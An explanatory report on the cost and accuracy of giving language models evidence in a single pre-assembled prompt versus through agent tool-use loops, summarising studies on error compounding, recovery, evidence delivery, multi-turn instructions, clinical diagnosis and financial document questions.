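The effect of such a tool also depends on the harness. Headroom, which sits between the agent and the provider, raised costs by 48.4% in Claude Code. In Codex it lowered them by an estimated 12.5% over 40 pairs of runs, but the time per task more than tripled. It reported no compression in either harness.

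### Cost at equal success

A run that fails quickly can be cheap, so a lower average cost per run may reflect more failures. Weinberger and Hozez therefore divide the total cost of all runs, including failed ones, by the number of successes.

Their clearest example comes from a small side experiment with pre-assembled prompts, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one call to fix each of 29 software problems. Compressing the prompt cut the cost per attempt by 17%. But the model solved two problems instead of five, so the cost per solved problem was 2.08 times as high. A difference of only three problems could be due to chance.

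In the same experiment, adding exact excerpts from the relevant files made each attempt 2.18 times as expensive, but the cost per solved problem fell by more than half because the model solved five problems instead of one. The researchers located these excerpts using the benchmark's reference data, which an assembly step in real use would not have.

Cost per success leaves out the losses that wrong answers cause. With caching, the loop in the worked example costs 22,700 against 60,000 for the prompt, so it would be cheaper per correct answer even if it were right only 38% as often. Few users would accept that trade, because an analyst who acts on a confident error about Calder's margin may lose far more than the price of the tokens. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, argues for this reason that token savings count only at equal success rates.

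Xu compared plain text search with a language server, a program that reports where each function in a codebase is defined and used. When the task was to find the files that needed changing, the language server raised token use per successful run by 6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 118% for Sonnet 4.6, but lowered it by 26% for the weaker Haiku 4.5. Xu's measure excludes the tokens spent on failed runs, which can be considerable. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens on the 100 problems that no model solved than on those that every model solved.

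### Why the bill is hard to predict

The cost of a pre-assembled prompt is largely known before the call, whereas n and k become known only during the run. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

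Better instructions may not make token use more consistent. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a 1.34-fold spread in token use between reruns of the same task description, and none of the descriptions it tested changed that spread.

Because cost grows with the square of n, an estimate based on the average number of calls is also too low. If half the runs take five calls and half take 15, the average is ten calls, but the average uncached input is 106,250 tokens, compared with 87,500 for a ten-call run.

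Some of the extra calls are avoidable. In *AgentLoop*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of requests through two agent frameworks and classed 49.8% of model calls in AutoGen as adding little or nothing useful, compared with 16.4% in LangGraph. Cutting a ten-call loop to five calls would reduce its uncached input from 87,500 tokens to 25,000, but the agent would need to be able to tell when it had enough evidence.

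### The chance of a correct answer

A pre-assembled prompt can fail because the evidence is missing or because the model doesn't use it properly. If a is the chance that the assembly step included the evidence, and u(L) is the chance that the model uses it correctly in a prompt of L tokens, then

P(prompt correct) = a · u(L).

With a = 0.90 and u = 0.95, the result is 0.855. Sending the whole document raises a to 1, but u may fall as the prompt gets longer (the next section covers the measurements). The formula ignores answers that the model gets right from memory or by luck.

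The simplest model of a loop assumes n necessary steps, each correct with probability q, and no way to recover from a mistake, so the chance of success is qⁿ. With q = 0.98 and ten steps, this is 0.82, slightly worse than the prompt. If the agent repairs half of its errors, the effective error rate per step falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance of success rises to 0.90, better than the prompt. Raising q itself to 0.99 would have the same effect, so one percentage point of accuracy per step is enough to reverse the ranking.

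Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. The number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(q).

For s = 0.5, this gives about 34 steps at q = 0.98, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Small gains in accuracy per step can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

The compounding argument applies to single prompts as well as loops. Sinha and colleagues trace its assumptions to 2023 slides by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of which was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes each token based on those before it, so a long chain of reasoning from a single prompt has many places to go wrong. Sinha and colleagues tested how many simple additions models could chain in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed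 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without any written reasoning, managed no more than six.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula qⁿ assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, then one word per turn, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50%.

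The researchers then rewrote the history to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more of a model's earlier answers were wrong, the more errors it made later. Larger models handled a long history better, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not affected by earlier errors, so this cause of dependence between errors may be weaker in current reasoning models.

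Errors also cluster in realistic tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used human labels of individual steps in software and computer-use runs. In software, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Hard tasks probably explain part of this, because they produce more errors throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues avoided that problem by inserting the errors themselves.

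Clustering can make success more likely. With the software figures, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If these errors were independent, 61% of ten-step runs would be free of errors, but with a 3.0% risk of error after each correct step, 74% would be. The runs that do go wrong tend to contain more errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, likewise concludes that outcomes tend toward one extreme or the other. It calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

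Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts, but eight of the ten open-weight models they tested did better on long tasks than predicted. The 396 tasks would take a person anything from a few minutes to more than two hours. The prediction treats a long task as four short ones. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, which gives a prediction of 0.758⁴ = 33% for the long ones, but it completed only 22.2%. Mistral Small 3.2 completed 62.6% of the long tasks against a prediction of 30%.

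The factor of four is also doubtful, because human working time predicts n poorly. Document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. The average score, which includes credit for partial completion, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

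### How often agents recover

The other weak assumption in qⁿ is that every mistake is fatal. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successful runs on 36 tasks and found that in 39% to 44% of those runs, the agent had made an error, noticed it and repaired it. Under qⁿ, all of these runs would count as failures.

Recovery varies greatly between tasks. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task after a first mistake in 72% of software runs but only 19% of computer-use runs. If these rates applied to the ten-step example, its chance of success would rise from 0.82 to 0.95 at the software rate and to 0.85 at the computer-use rate. The software agents recovered because failing tests and error messages exposed their mistakes. They were no better at spotting mistakes themselves, and overlooked 76% of them. Without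 such a signal, agents noticed a mistake in only about one run in seven. An agent would therefore probably miss a mistake like reading the wrong column in the Calder Pumps question, which produces no error message.

Sometimes the agent already has the information it needs to recover from a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence against the mistake appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model labeled the runs, so these percentages are less certain than they would be with human labels.

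Wang and colleagues also use a small model to show why recovery matters so much in long runs. An agent on the right track has a 3% chance of making an error at each step. After an error, it has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently and some chance of recovering. Its chance of avoiding permanent failure over 100 steps is 10% if it can't recover, and about 60% if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

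Those parameters are invented, like the ones in the worked examples here, and real values can come only from experiments. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the growth of errors over long runs as an open question. The values also depend on one another. Limiting *n* to save money gives the agent fewer chances to find evidence or repair a mistake, and adding text to a prompt to raise *a* may lower *u*. A crossover between the two approaches measured on one set of tasks, such as the one at about 30,000 tokens discussed under software tasks, may therefore not hold for another model or harness.

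## Experiments that keep the evidence fixed and change how it arrives

A loop and a single prompt can score differently because one had evidence the other lacked, or because the model used the same evidence better or worse depending on how it arrived. In the formula for a single prompt's success, a stands for access to the evidence and u(L) for its use. If both arms get the same evidence and only the delivery changes, any difference in accuracy comes from use.

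Some experiments hold the evidence fixed more strictly than others. In the strict version, agents in both arms have the same text in their context by the time they answer. In a looser version, agents in both arms can obtain the same text, but those in one arm have to open a file or ask for it. If they fail to do so, that failure counts as an effect of how the evidence was delivered.

### A simulator's report, in the context or in a file

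When a tool returns a long result, the harness can paste it into the conversation or save it to a file that the model can open when needed. Many harnesses now save long results to files because this uses fewer tokens. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) measured how saving results to files affects accuracy. The tool was PHREEQC, which simulates water chemistry and always gives the same output for the same input.

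They took 200 multiple-choice questions from an earlier benchmark, ran the simulations themselves, and kept the 158 questions whose answers they could reproduce exactly. Each question describes a simulation and asks for one result, such as an acidity level. The wrong numerical options usually differ from the right one only in the last digit, so a model can't find the answer by estimating. Without the simulator, no model scored above 46.2%.

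The agents could read, write and list files and run the simulator, for up to 24 steps. In one condition, the tool result contained the simulator's report, truncated at 100,000 characters. In the other, the agent received a list of the report's sections with their line numbers and had to open the parts it wanted.

| Model | Report in context | Report in a file | Difference over all runs, in points (95% interval) |
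|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 67.7% | 57.0% | −11.3 (−18.0 to −4.9) |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | 57.0% | −7.9 (−14.9 to −0.9) |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 75.3% | +0.2 (−5.5 to +5.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.1% | 91.8% | −0.5 (−3.8 to +3.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 87.3% | −0.6 (−3.8 to +2.5) |

The two accuracy columns come from one run each, while the differences pool every run. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 lost accuracy when the report was in a file, although GPT-5.2's loss is not statistically significant after a correction for testing five models. The other three models had no detectable loss. Putting the report in a file reduced input tokens by only about 6% for GPT-5.2 and about 13% for GPT-5.1.

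A sixth model, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 50.0% to 27.8%, but for a different reason. It used all 24 steps without answering on 80 questions when it had to open the report, and on 33 when the report was in context. Its readable answers were right more than 90% of the time in both conditions. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because it so often gave no usable answer.

### Computed, seen and used

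PHREEQC always writes its report, but an agent can also have it write chosen quantities to a second file, with more digits. The GPT models often read only this second file. When the report was in a file, GPT-5.2 opened no part of it in 60% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.4 in 42%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened no part of it in about 10%.

One question asked for the pH after a small amount of sulfuric acid is added to pure water, and its options included 2.750 and 2.751. GPT-5.1 ran the right simulation, opened its own file and found 2.75065, but it answered 2.750, truncating the value instead of rounding it. It never opened the report, which gives 2.751. Among runs where truncating and rounding led to different options, GPT-5.2 chose the truncated value in 26 of 35, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27 and Sonnet in 1 of 35.

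Final accuracy cannot distinguish this mistake from a wrong simulation. Zhang and colleagues therefore re-ran all 11,007 simulator calls that the agents had made and searched every tool result the agents had received. For the 137 questions with numerical answers, this let them work out three rates without relying on a human or a model as judge:

- **Computed:** the share of runs in which one of the agent's own simulations printed the right value.
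- **Seen:** the share of those runs in which the value reached the agent.
- **Used:** the share of those runs, in turn, in which the agent chose the right option.

| Model and delivery | Computed | Seen | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, in context | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1, in a file | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2, in context | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, in a file | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
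| GPT-5.4, in context | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, in a file | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often in both conditions. They were less accurate with the report in a file because they saw the value less often, or saw it and still chose the wrong answer. GPT-5.4 had the same problem, but it also computed the right value more often with the report in a file. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so its final answers alone would not have revealed the problem.

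The automatic labels are fairly dependable, since the researchers read 58 of the numerical runs themselves and agreed with the label in 52. The method needs a tool that gives identical output on every run, which rules out live web search.

### The same simulation, continued twice

The two conditions still differed in more than how the evidence arrived. The agents wrote their own simulations, so the simulations could have differed too. Agents with the report in context were also told to open files only if necessary, while the others were told to use the file reader.

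To remove these differences, Zhang and colleagues took GPT-5.2's earlier runs and stopped each one at its first successful simulation, before the model had seen the result. GPT-5.2 then continued from each of these 131 starting points three times with the report in context and three times with only the list of sections. Both arms had the same history, instructions, files and remaining steps, and neither could run the simulator again.

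GPT-5.2 answered 280 of 393 correctly with the report in context (71.2%) and 243 of 393 with the report in a file (61.8%). The 9.4-point loss has a 95% interval of 4.6 to 14.5 points. It was just as large on the 115 reports short enough to paste whole, so cutting long reports doesn't explain it. This is the strongest evidence in the study that delivery alone can lower accuracy, though it covers only one model.

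### Naming the right file

If the agents failed because they read the wrong file, telling them which one to trust should help. Zhang and colleagues told the agents that the report contained the authoritative values and that they should not answer from their own files. The GPT models then skipped the report in fewer than 2% of runs, and they used the right value about 99% of the time when they saw it. GPT-5.2 returned to roughly its in-context accuracy, and GPT-5.4 rose to 81.6%, about eight points above its earlier results in either condition. GPT-5.1 improved but stayed about five points below its in-context accuracy.

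Telling GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to round correctly did not help. They skipped the report about as often as before and still cut off digits instead of rounding in 31 of 44 cases where it mattered. For these two models, pasting the report into the context whenever it fit worked about as well as naming the file. Pasting is also easier to apply widely, because the developer doesn't need to know which of a tool's outputs is authoritative.

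Using the wrong file hurt accuracy here because the answer options required exactly the report's precision. In a version without options, GPT-5.4 skipped the report on 97 of 145 questions, but this did little harm because the grading accepted extra digits. The GPT models also ran without any setting for reasoning effort, so more explicit reasoning might change the result.

The agents in both arms of this study chose and ran their own simulations. The study therefore tests only one difference between a pre-assembled prompt and a loop, namely whether text is already in the context or requires another tool call. Results from other studies conflict on this point. Zhang and colleagues cite one in which putting search results in files lowered accuracy in nine of ten combinations of harness and model. In another, putting a database's structure in files slightly helped the leading models and hurt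 open-weight ones.

### The same instructions, at once or over several turns

A loop also spreads information over time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied the effect of this in ordinary conversations. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems. For example, a problem about making snowballs became a question followed by separate statements of the target, the rate of production and the rate of melting.

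The experiment compared three ways of delivering each instruction. The model received the original instruction in one message, its pieces as a bulleted list in one message, or at most one piece per turn from a user simulated by GPT-4o-mini. With 15 models and ten runs per condition, the experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations.

In the control condition, models given the rejoined pieces kept 95.1% of their score on the original instructions, so splitting and rewording the instructions did little damage by itself. When the pieces arrived over several turns, scores fell by an average of 39%. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, scores fell with as few as two turns.

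The researchers also tried repeating information during the conversation. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| Delivery | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces rejoined in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

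The fourth row is the most informative about agents. The final message in that condition contains the same pieces as the rejoined prompt, so the main difference is the conversation before it. That history lowered GPT-4o's score by 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 18.

Much of the drop in performance came from inconsistency between runs. Laban and Hayashi compared a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction with its 10th-percentile score. When the instruction was split over several turns, the 90th-percentile score was 16% lower than with the full instruction, and the gap between the two scores more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, nearly closed this gap for GPT-4o when it had the full instruction, but a gap of about 30 points remained in the multi-turn conversations.

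The models tended to propose complete answers too early, fill in missing details with guesses and then keep relying on them. They also gave most weight to the first and last turns. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, models that reasoned first were unaffected by earlier errors, perhaps because keeping a running total requires no guessing.

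Translation was the one task without this problem. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored about as well when a document arrived two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. Each pair of sentences could be translated almost independently, so a new pair rarely changed the earlier work. By the same reasoning, performance should drop less in a loop that looks up ten unrelated figures than in one where each result changes the meaning of the previous one.

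### How far this applies to tool results

Simulated users, rather than tools, supplied the pieces in these conversations. The model began with an incomplete task and no warning that more was coming. In a typical tool-use loop, the model has the complete question from the start and receives each new piece in response to its own tool call, so it has less reason to guess. On the other hand, a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so models had several attempts in the multi-turn condition and only one in the others. The loss could have been larger if every condition had allowed only one attempt.

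Newer models still do worse when instructions are split. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared full and split instructions on the same six kinds of task. On a 100-point scale, splitting the instructions lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with full instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost fewer points.

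They then tested how much of the loss came from the models' own earlier replies. They replayed the user's messages exactly but replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the average loss, but there were large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most with generating calls to outside programs and hurt coding, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. In a smaller test, replacements as long as the original replies had the same effect as short ones, so the benefit did not come from a shorter history.

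This is evidence against deleting all of a model's earlier work. It also doesn't explain most of the loss, since the user's messages were still spread over several turns.

Training can remove much of this weakness. *Found in Conversation*, a 2026 study of models that learn from their own single-prompt performance, closed 75% to 100% of the performance gap between rejoined and spread-out instructions, but the training made the smallest model worse at single prompts. The weakness therefore comes at least partly from how developers train models, and may shrink as they train more on long interactions.

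Adding a search makes the evidence harder to hold constant. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that RAG systems also did worse when a question arrived in pieces, whichever search method they used. One reason is that the wording of each piece changes what the search finds. Researchers running a multi-turn RAG test can therefore confuse a failure to use passages with a failure to retrieve them, unless they supply the same passages in both arms.

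### Patient records, whole or test by test

An earlier medical comparison is closer to a real loop. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis or an inflamed gallbladder or colon. In one setup, the model received the patient's history, physical examination, relevant laboratory results and scans all at once. In the other, it received only the history and had to request the rest.

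| Model | Full record | Requested test by test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

All three models lost between 11 and 13 points when they had to gather the information. Unlike the replayed simulations, this comparison does not separate the effect of how information arrived from the effect of whether the model received it, because a model could fail to order a test. WizardLM asked for a physical examination in only 64% of cases. OASST ordered pancreatic enzyme tests for only 57% of the patients with pancreatitis, which helps explain why it diagnosed just 44% of them correctly.

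The results are now mainly of historical interest. The data's terms of use prevented the researchers from sending records to outside companies, so they tested models based on Llama 2, which were poor at using tools. The models invented a nonexistent tool once every two to five patients. They also had trouble telling whether a laboratory value was above or below the normal range printed beside it.

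More recent work has mostly studied how well models gather evidence. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into interactive ones. The model starts with a short summary and asks for findings, and a second model with access to the case file answers. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly and ordered tests costing $7,850 per case, while GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% correctly and ordered tests costing $2,745. Earlier studies that gave models whole cases asked for a list of possible diagnoses instead of one, so their scores can't be compared with these.

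Even so, the study shows how much the choice of questions matters. Nori and colleagues had o3 play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenged the leading diagnosis and one who watched the costs. One version of this panel reached 79.9% accuracy at $2,397 per case, less than a third of the cost of o3 alone. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 alone suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered scans costing thousands of dollars and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitizer first and solved the case for $795. The model calls cost only about 15 cents per case, so the cost of gathering evidence matters far more in this setting.

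The second model also invented plausible results for tests missing from the published case, to avoid hinting that a request was off track. This makes the consultation more realistic, but two runs can receive different evidence. *DynamicDx* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosis from video, instead answers every model from the same fixed record and returns "not available" for anything the record lacks. The model first describes the video, then asks questions and orders tests, so the researchers can tell whether a missed diagnosis began with how the model interpreted the video or with the evidence it requested.

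*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) controls the evidence more tightly by revealing psychiatric cases one section at a time in a fixed order. After each section, the model can diagnose, ask for more or abstain. The benchmark compares when the model commits with the earliest section at which psychiatrists thought they had enough information. This isolates the decision to stop, which Hager and colleagues could not separate from the choice of tests.

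### When everything is in the prompt and the model misses it

So far, models have mostly done better with all the evidence in one message, but they can still do badly with it. In the same clinical study, Hager and colleagues found that extra information often hurt performance. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6% when it received only the history and laboratory results instead of the full record. Reordering the examination, laboratory results and scans changed its accuracy on the same disease by up to 18.0%. The best order differed between diseases, so a doctor would have needed to know the diagnosis to choose it.

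In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) compared prompts with a larger difference in length. They used 500 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant, with an average of 48 conversations per question. One arm put the entire history into the prompt, while the others selected part of it first.

| What the model received | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The entire history | about 106,000 | 27.0% |
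| Five conversations selected by search | about 11,000 | 45.8% |
| Twelve messages selected by search | about 3,000 | 52.6% |

Every full history fit into the context window, so the low score came from how the model used the text, not from missing text. In the formula, a was 1, but u was only about 0.27. Accuracy nearly doubled with the selected messages, even though they must sometimes have left out evidence. It was still 50.6% when the researchers cut the selection further, to 1,000 tokens.

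The model was Qwen3-4B, which is very small by current standards, with its thinking mode off. A leading model would probably lose much less. The result also does not favor loops, because the system searched only once, before the model answered, so both arms were pre-assembled prompts, one long and one short.

Length was not the only problem. Qin and Lu also gave the same model a list of 455 facts, about 6,000 tokens, in which later entries replaced earlier ones. With the whole list in the prompt, the model answered 32% of simple questions correctly and gave an outdated value in 80% of the cases where they could check for one. With twelve facts selected by search and labelled with their position in the list, it scored 94%. They also report a score of 0% for the full-list method on a much longer list, but that prompt held only the last 5% of the facts, so the score reflects missing facts.

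The order of the text also mattered. The researchers moved an object eight times in a simulated household and asked the model where it was. The model was right 25% of the time when it received the ten most relevant messages in order of similarity to the question, 64% when those messages carried time labels, and 94% when it received only the messages about that object, in the order they had arrived. The search had found nearly all the relevant messages in every case, so the model's main difficulty was reconstructing the sequence. A tool-use loop keeps results in the order they arrive, which helps only if that matches the order of events.

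Stronger models appear less sensitive to how a conversation develops. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants kept using earlier evidence, including images, as the conversation changed. GPT-5 retained 94% of its correct uses of evidence and Claude 4.5 Haiku retained 74%, while most open-weight models deteriorated more.

These findings are consistent with those from the chemistry simulator. Most of the simulator's reports were under 100,000 characters, perhaps 25,000 tokens, and the models reading them were much larger than Qwen3-4B. Pasting in the reports meant the agent didn't have to make a choice it often got wrong. Selection helped the smaller model with a different problem, a 106,000-token history that was mostly irrelevant. A developer therefore has good reason to put text into the context when it is relevant and fits comfortably, and to select from it when it is long and mostly irrelevant.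 The length at which selection becomes better depends on the model, and none of these experiments measured it for a current leading model.

### What fixing the evidence leaves out

Experiments that keep the evidence fixed can identify a cause, but they leave out much of what a loop does, which is to find evidence or fail to find it.

Changing how evidence arrives can leave most of a model's errors in place. In the chemistry study, GPT-5.2 scored 9.4 points lower when it had to open the report itself. But even with the report in context, it never computed the right value on 35% of the numerical questions, and no change in delivery could have corrected those runs. A human expert who tried 75 of the questions had a similar weakness, choosing a wrong option only twice but failing on 13 questions to produce a result that matched any option. For Calder Pumps, a test that keeps the evidence fixed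 could show whether a model uses Note 14 equally well from a prompt and from a tool result, but not how often the model would open the note.

Researchers can measure the effect of evidence gathering only by letting each system gather its own evidence, which brings back differences in access, budget and prompting. A partial solution is to put everything the task is known to require into the single prompt, as some bug-fixing experiments do with the relevant files. In real use, though, those requirements are rarely known when the prompt is assembled.

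## Comparisons on document and search questions

Published comparisons differ on how much a loop helps when each system has to find its own evidence. In one study of questions about company filings, adding tools raised accuracy from 6% to 46%. In another, on financial questions, a fixed pipeline gave better answers than a loop and used little more than a third as many input tokens. Much of the difference comes from how well the researchers built the non-loop system.

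### Adding tools to retrieved passages

Uniyal, Singh and Nadel (2026), in *Agentic Context Strategies for Multi-Format Document Understanding*, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 50 questions from each of three benchmarks. DocFinQA asks about company filings, TAT-QA about short financial reports with tables, and SlideVQA about the text of presentations. In the passages-only arm, software searched the document and put ten passages into the prompt. With tools, the model could also search for and read more. Other arms started from the whole document, an outline or nothing. On DocFinQA, the scores were:

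| What the model received | Best model | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten passages | 6% (GPT-5) | 3.7% |
| Whole document | 22% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 19.0% |
| Whole document, plus tools | 40% (Claude Opus 4) | 27.0% |
| Ten passages, plus tools | 46% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 28.3% |
| Outline, plus tools | 42% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 25.7% |
| Tools only | 42% (Claude Opus 4) | 31.3% |

The paper's main table reports only the best model's score in each arm, so its 40-point gain compares GPT-5 without tools to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with them. Averaged over all six models, tools added 25 points to the passages and 8 points to the whole document. With passages and tools, Sonnet scored 46%, up from 18% with the whole document, but Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored within two points of their whole-document results.

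The results for the other two benchmarks show the same pattern but are less reliable. In the main table, the best passages-only scores are 8% on TAT-QA and 10% on SlideVQA, rising to 43% and 38% with tools. A score of 43% is impossible with 50 questions, since each is worth two percentage points. A bar chart in the same paper shows passages-only scores of 24.3%, 31.2% and 19.8% on the three benchmarks, far above the table's 6%, 8% and 10%. In the chart, tools add 21 to 22 points on all three benchmarks, although the caption repeats the larger gains from the table.

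### Problems with the single-prompt arms

The whole-document arm cut documents off at 32,000 tokens. Uniyal and colleagues put the average DocFinQA filing at about 15,000 tokens, which would make the cutoff harmless. But *DocFinQA* (Reddy, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports an average of 123,000 words, or roughly 165,000 tokens, and estimates that even a 128,000-token limit would leave more than 40% of the filings unanswerable. If those figures are right, the whole-document arm included only about a fifth of an average filing.

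If the lower figure is right, twenty passages of 1,000 tokens would cover an entire filing, even allowing for overlap. It is then hard to explain why Sonnet scored only 8% with twenty passages but 18% with the whole document. The same problem arises with TAT-QA, whose documents average about 260 words, so one passage should usually contain a whole document. Missing text can't explain a score of 8% there, unless the search ran over many documents at once.

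The search method was also basic. It ranked passages by the words they shared with the question, giving rare words more weight, so a question about profitability would not match a passage that lists only operating income and revenue. Reddy and colleagues had already found that a similar method performed poorly on these filings. But when Uniyal and colleagues replaced word matching with a model that compares meanings, the passages-only score rose only from 6% to 10%.

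Other fixed pipelines have done far better on DocFinQA. Reddy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a much older model, one or three retrieved passages and got 36.4% with an off-the-shelf search model and 42.6% with one trained on the benchmark. GPT-4 reached 47.5% on 200 questions about filings of at least 100,000 tokens. Their prompts included worked examples, and the models wrote short programs to do the arithmetic, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the 46% for tools. But they show that 6% is a poor estimate of what a single prompt can achieve.

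### Repetition, choice and reasoning

Uniyal and colleagues also used DocFinQA to try to separate the effect of searching repeatedly from that of choosing what to read. Repeating the fixed search three times raised accuracy from 6% to 18%, and repeating it five times raised it to 24%. Accuracy was 14% with tools that returned random passages, 16% with tools that went through the document in order, and 46% when the model chose what to read.

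Choosing what to read therefore improved the loop's score, but the loop was also allowed more tool calls, up to 15. It scored 28% when limited to three calls and 36% when limited to five. With the same number of calls, choosing what to read scored 10 to 12 points higher than repeated search, about half the reported difference of 22 points.

Reasoning accounted for another part of the gap. A baseline with no written reasoning and no tools scored 22%. Asking for a chain of thought raised this to 28%, and 10,000 tokens of extended thinking raised it to 32%. Tools alone scored 40%, and tools with extended thinking scored 48%. With the same thinking allowance in both arms, tools added 16 points, or eight questions out of 50.

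Runs with seven to ten tool calls were the most accurate, at 51.5%, while accuracy was 10% for runs with 16 or more (above the stated limit). Hard questions probably lead to more calls, and raising the limit from ten to 15 increased overall accuracy from 42% to 46%, so the low accuracy of the longest runs isn't a reason for developers to stop agents earlier.

### Abstentions and confident errors

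Uniyal and colleagues also report that tools made models abstain less but make more confident errors. Abstentions fell from 24% of questions in the baseline without reasoning to 14% with tools. But wrong answers also fell in that comparison, from 54% to 46%, because correct answers rose by more than abstentions fell.

The evidence for more confident errors comes from a sample of 100 failures, with and without tools. Without tools, 62% of failures were due to missing context, 12% to calculation errors and 4% to invented facts. With tools, the shares were 18%, 34% and 10%, but of a smaller number of failures. Combined with the headline scores of 6% without tools and 46% with them, these shares imply that failures from missing context fell from about 58 to 10 per 100 questions, while all other errors rose from about 36 to 44. These other errors can be harder to spot, because a model that lacks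 context may abstain, while a miscalculated margin looks like any other answer. On this estimate, an analyst would get 40 more correct answers per 100 questions and about eight more hard-to-spot errors.

A loop can also make a model more cautious. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an agent framework for research groups, compared a loop with a prompt that contained no documents. On 199 questions, the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b answered 81 correctly and 87 incorrectly from memory, and left 31 unanswered. In the loop, it answered 112 correctly and 13 incorrectly, and left 74 unanswered.

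Part of that gain came from outside sources, which the loop could also reach. gpt-oss-20b gained 15.6 points over the bare prompt with full access, but only 7.5 points, which was not statistically significant, when limited to the local collection. Qwen3.6, a stronger model, gained 36.7 points with the local collection alone and another 16.6 with the outside sources.

### What perfect assembly would be worth

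Researchers can measure how much accuracy a system loses by selecting the wrong text if they compare its score with the score the same model gets when given exactly the evidence identified in the benchmark's answer key. Suresh and colleagues did this with the 150 questions in FinanceBench. Their loop answered 92% correctly with GPT-5-mini, and the same model answered 94% correctly when given the right pages.

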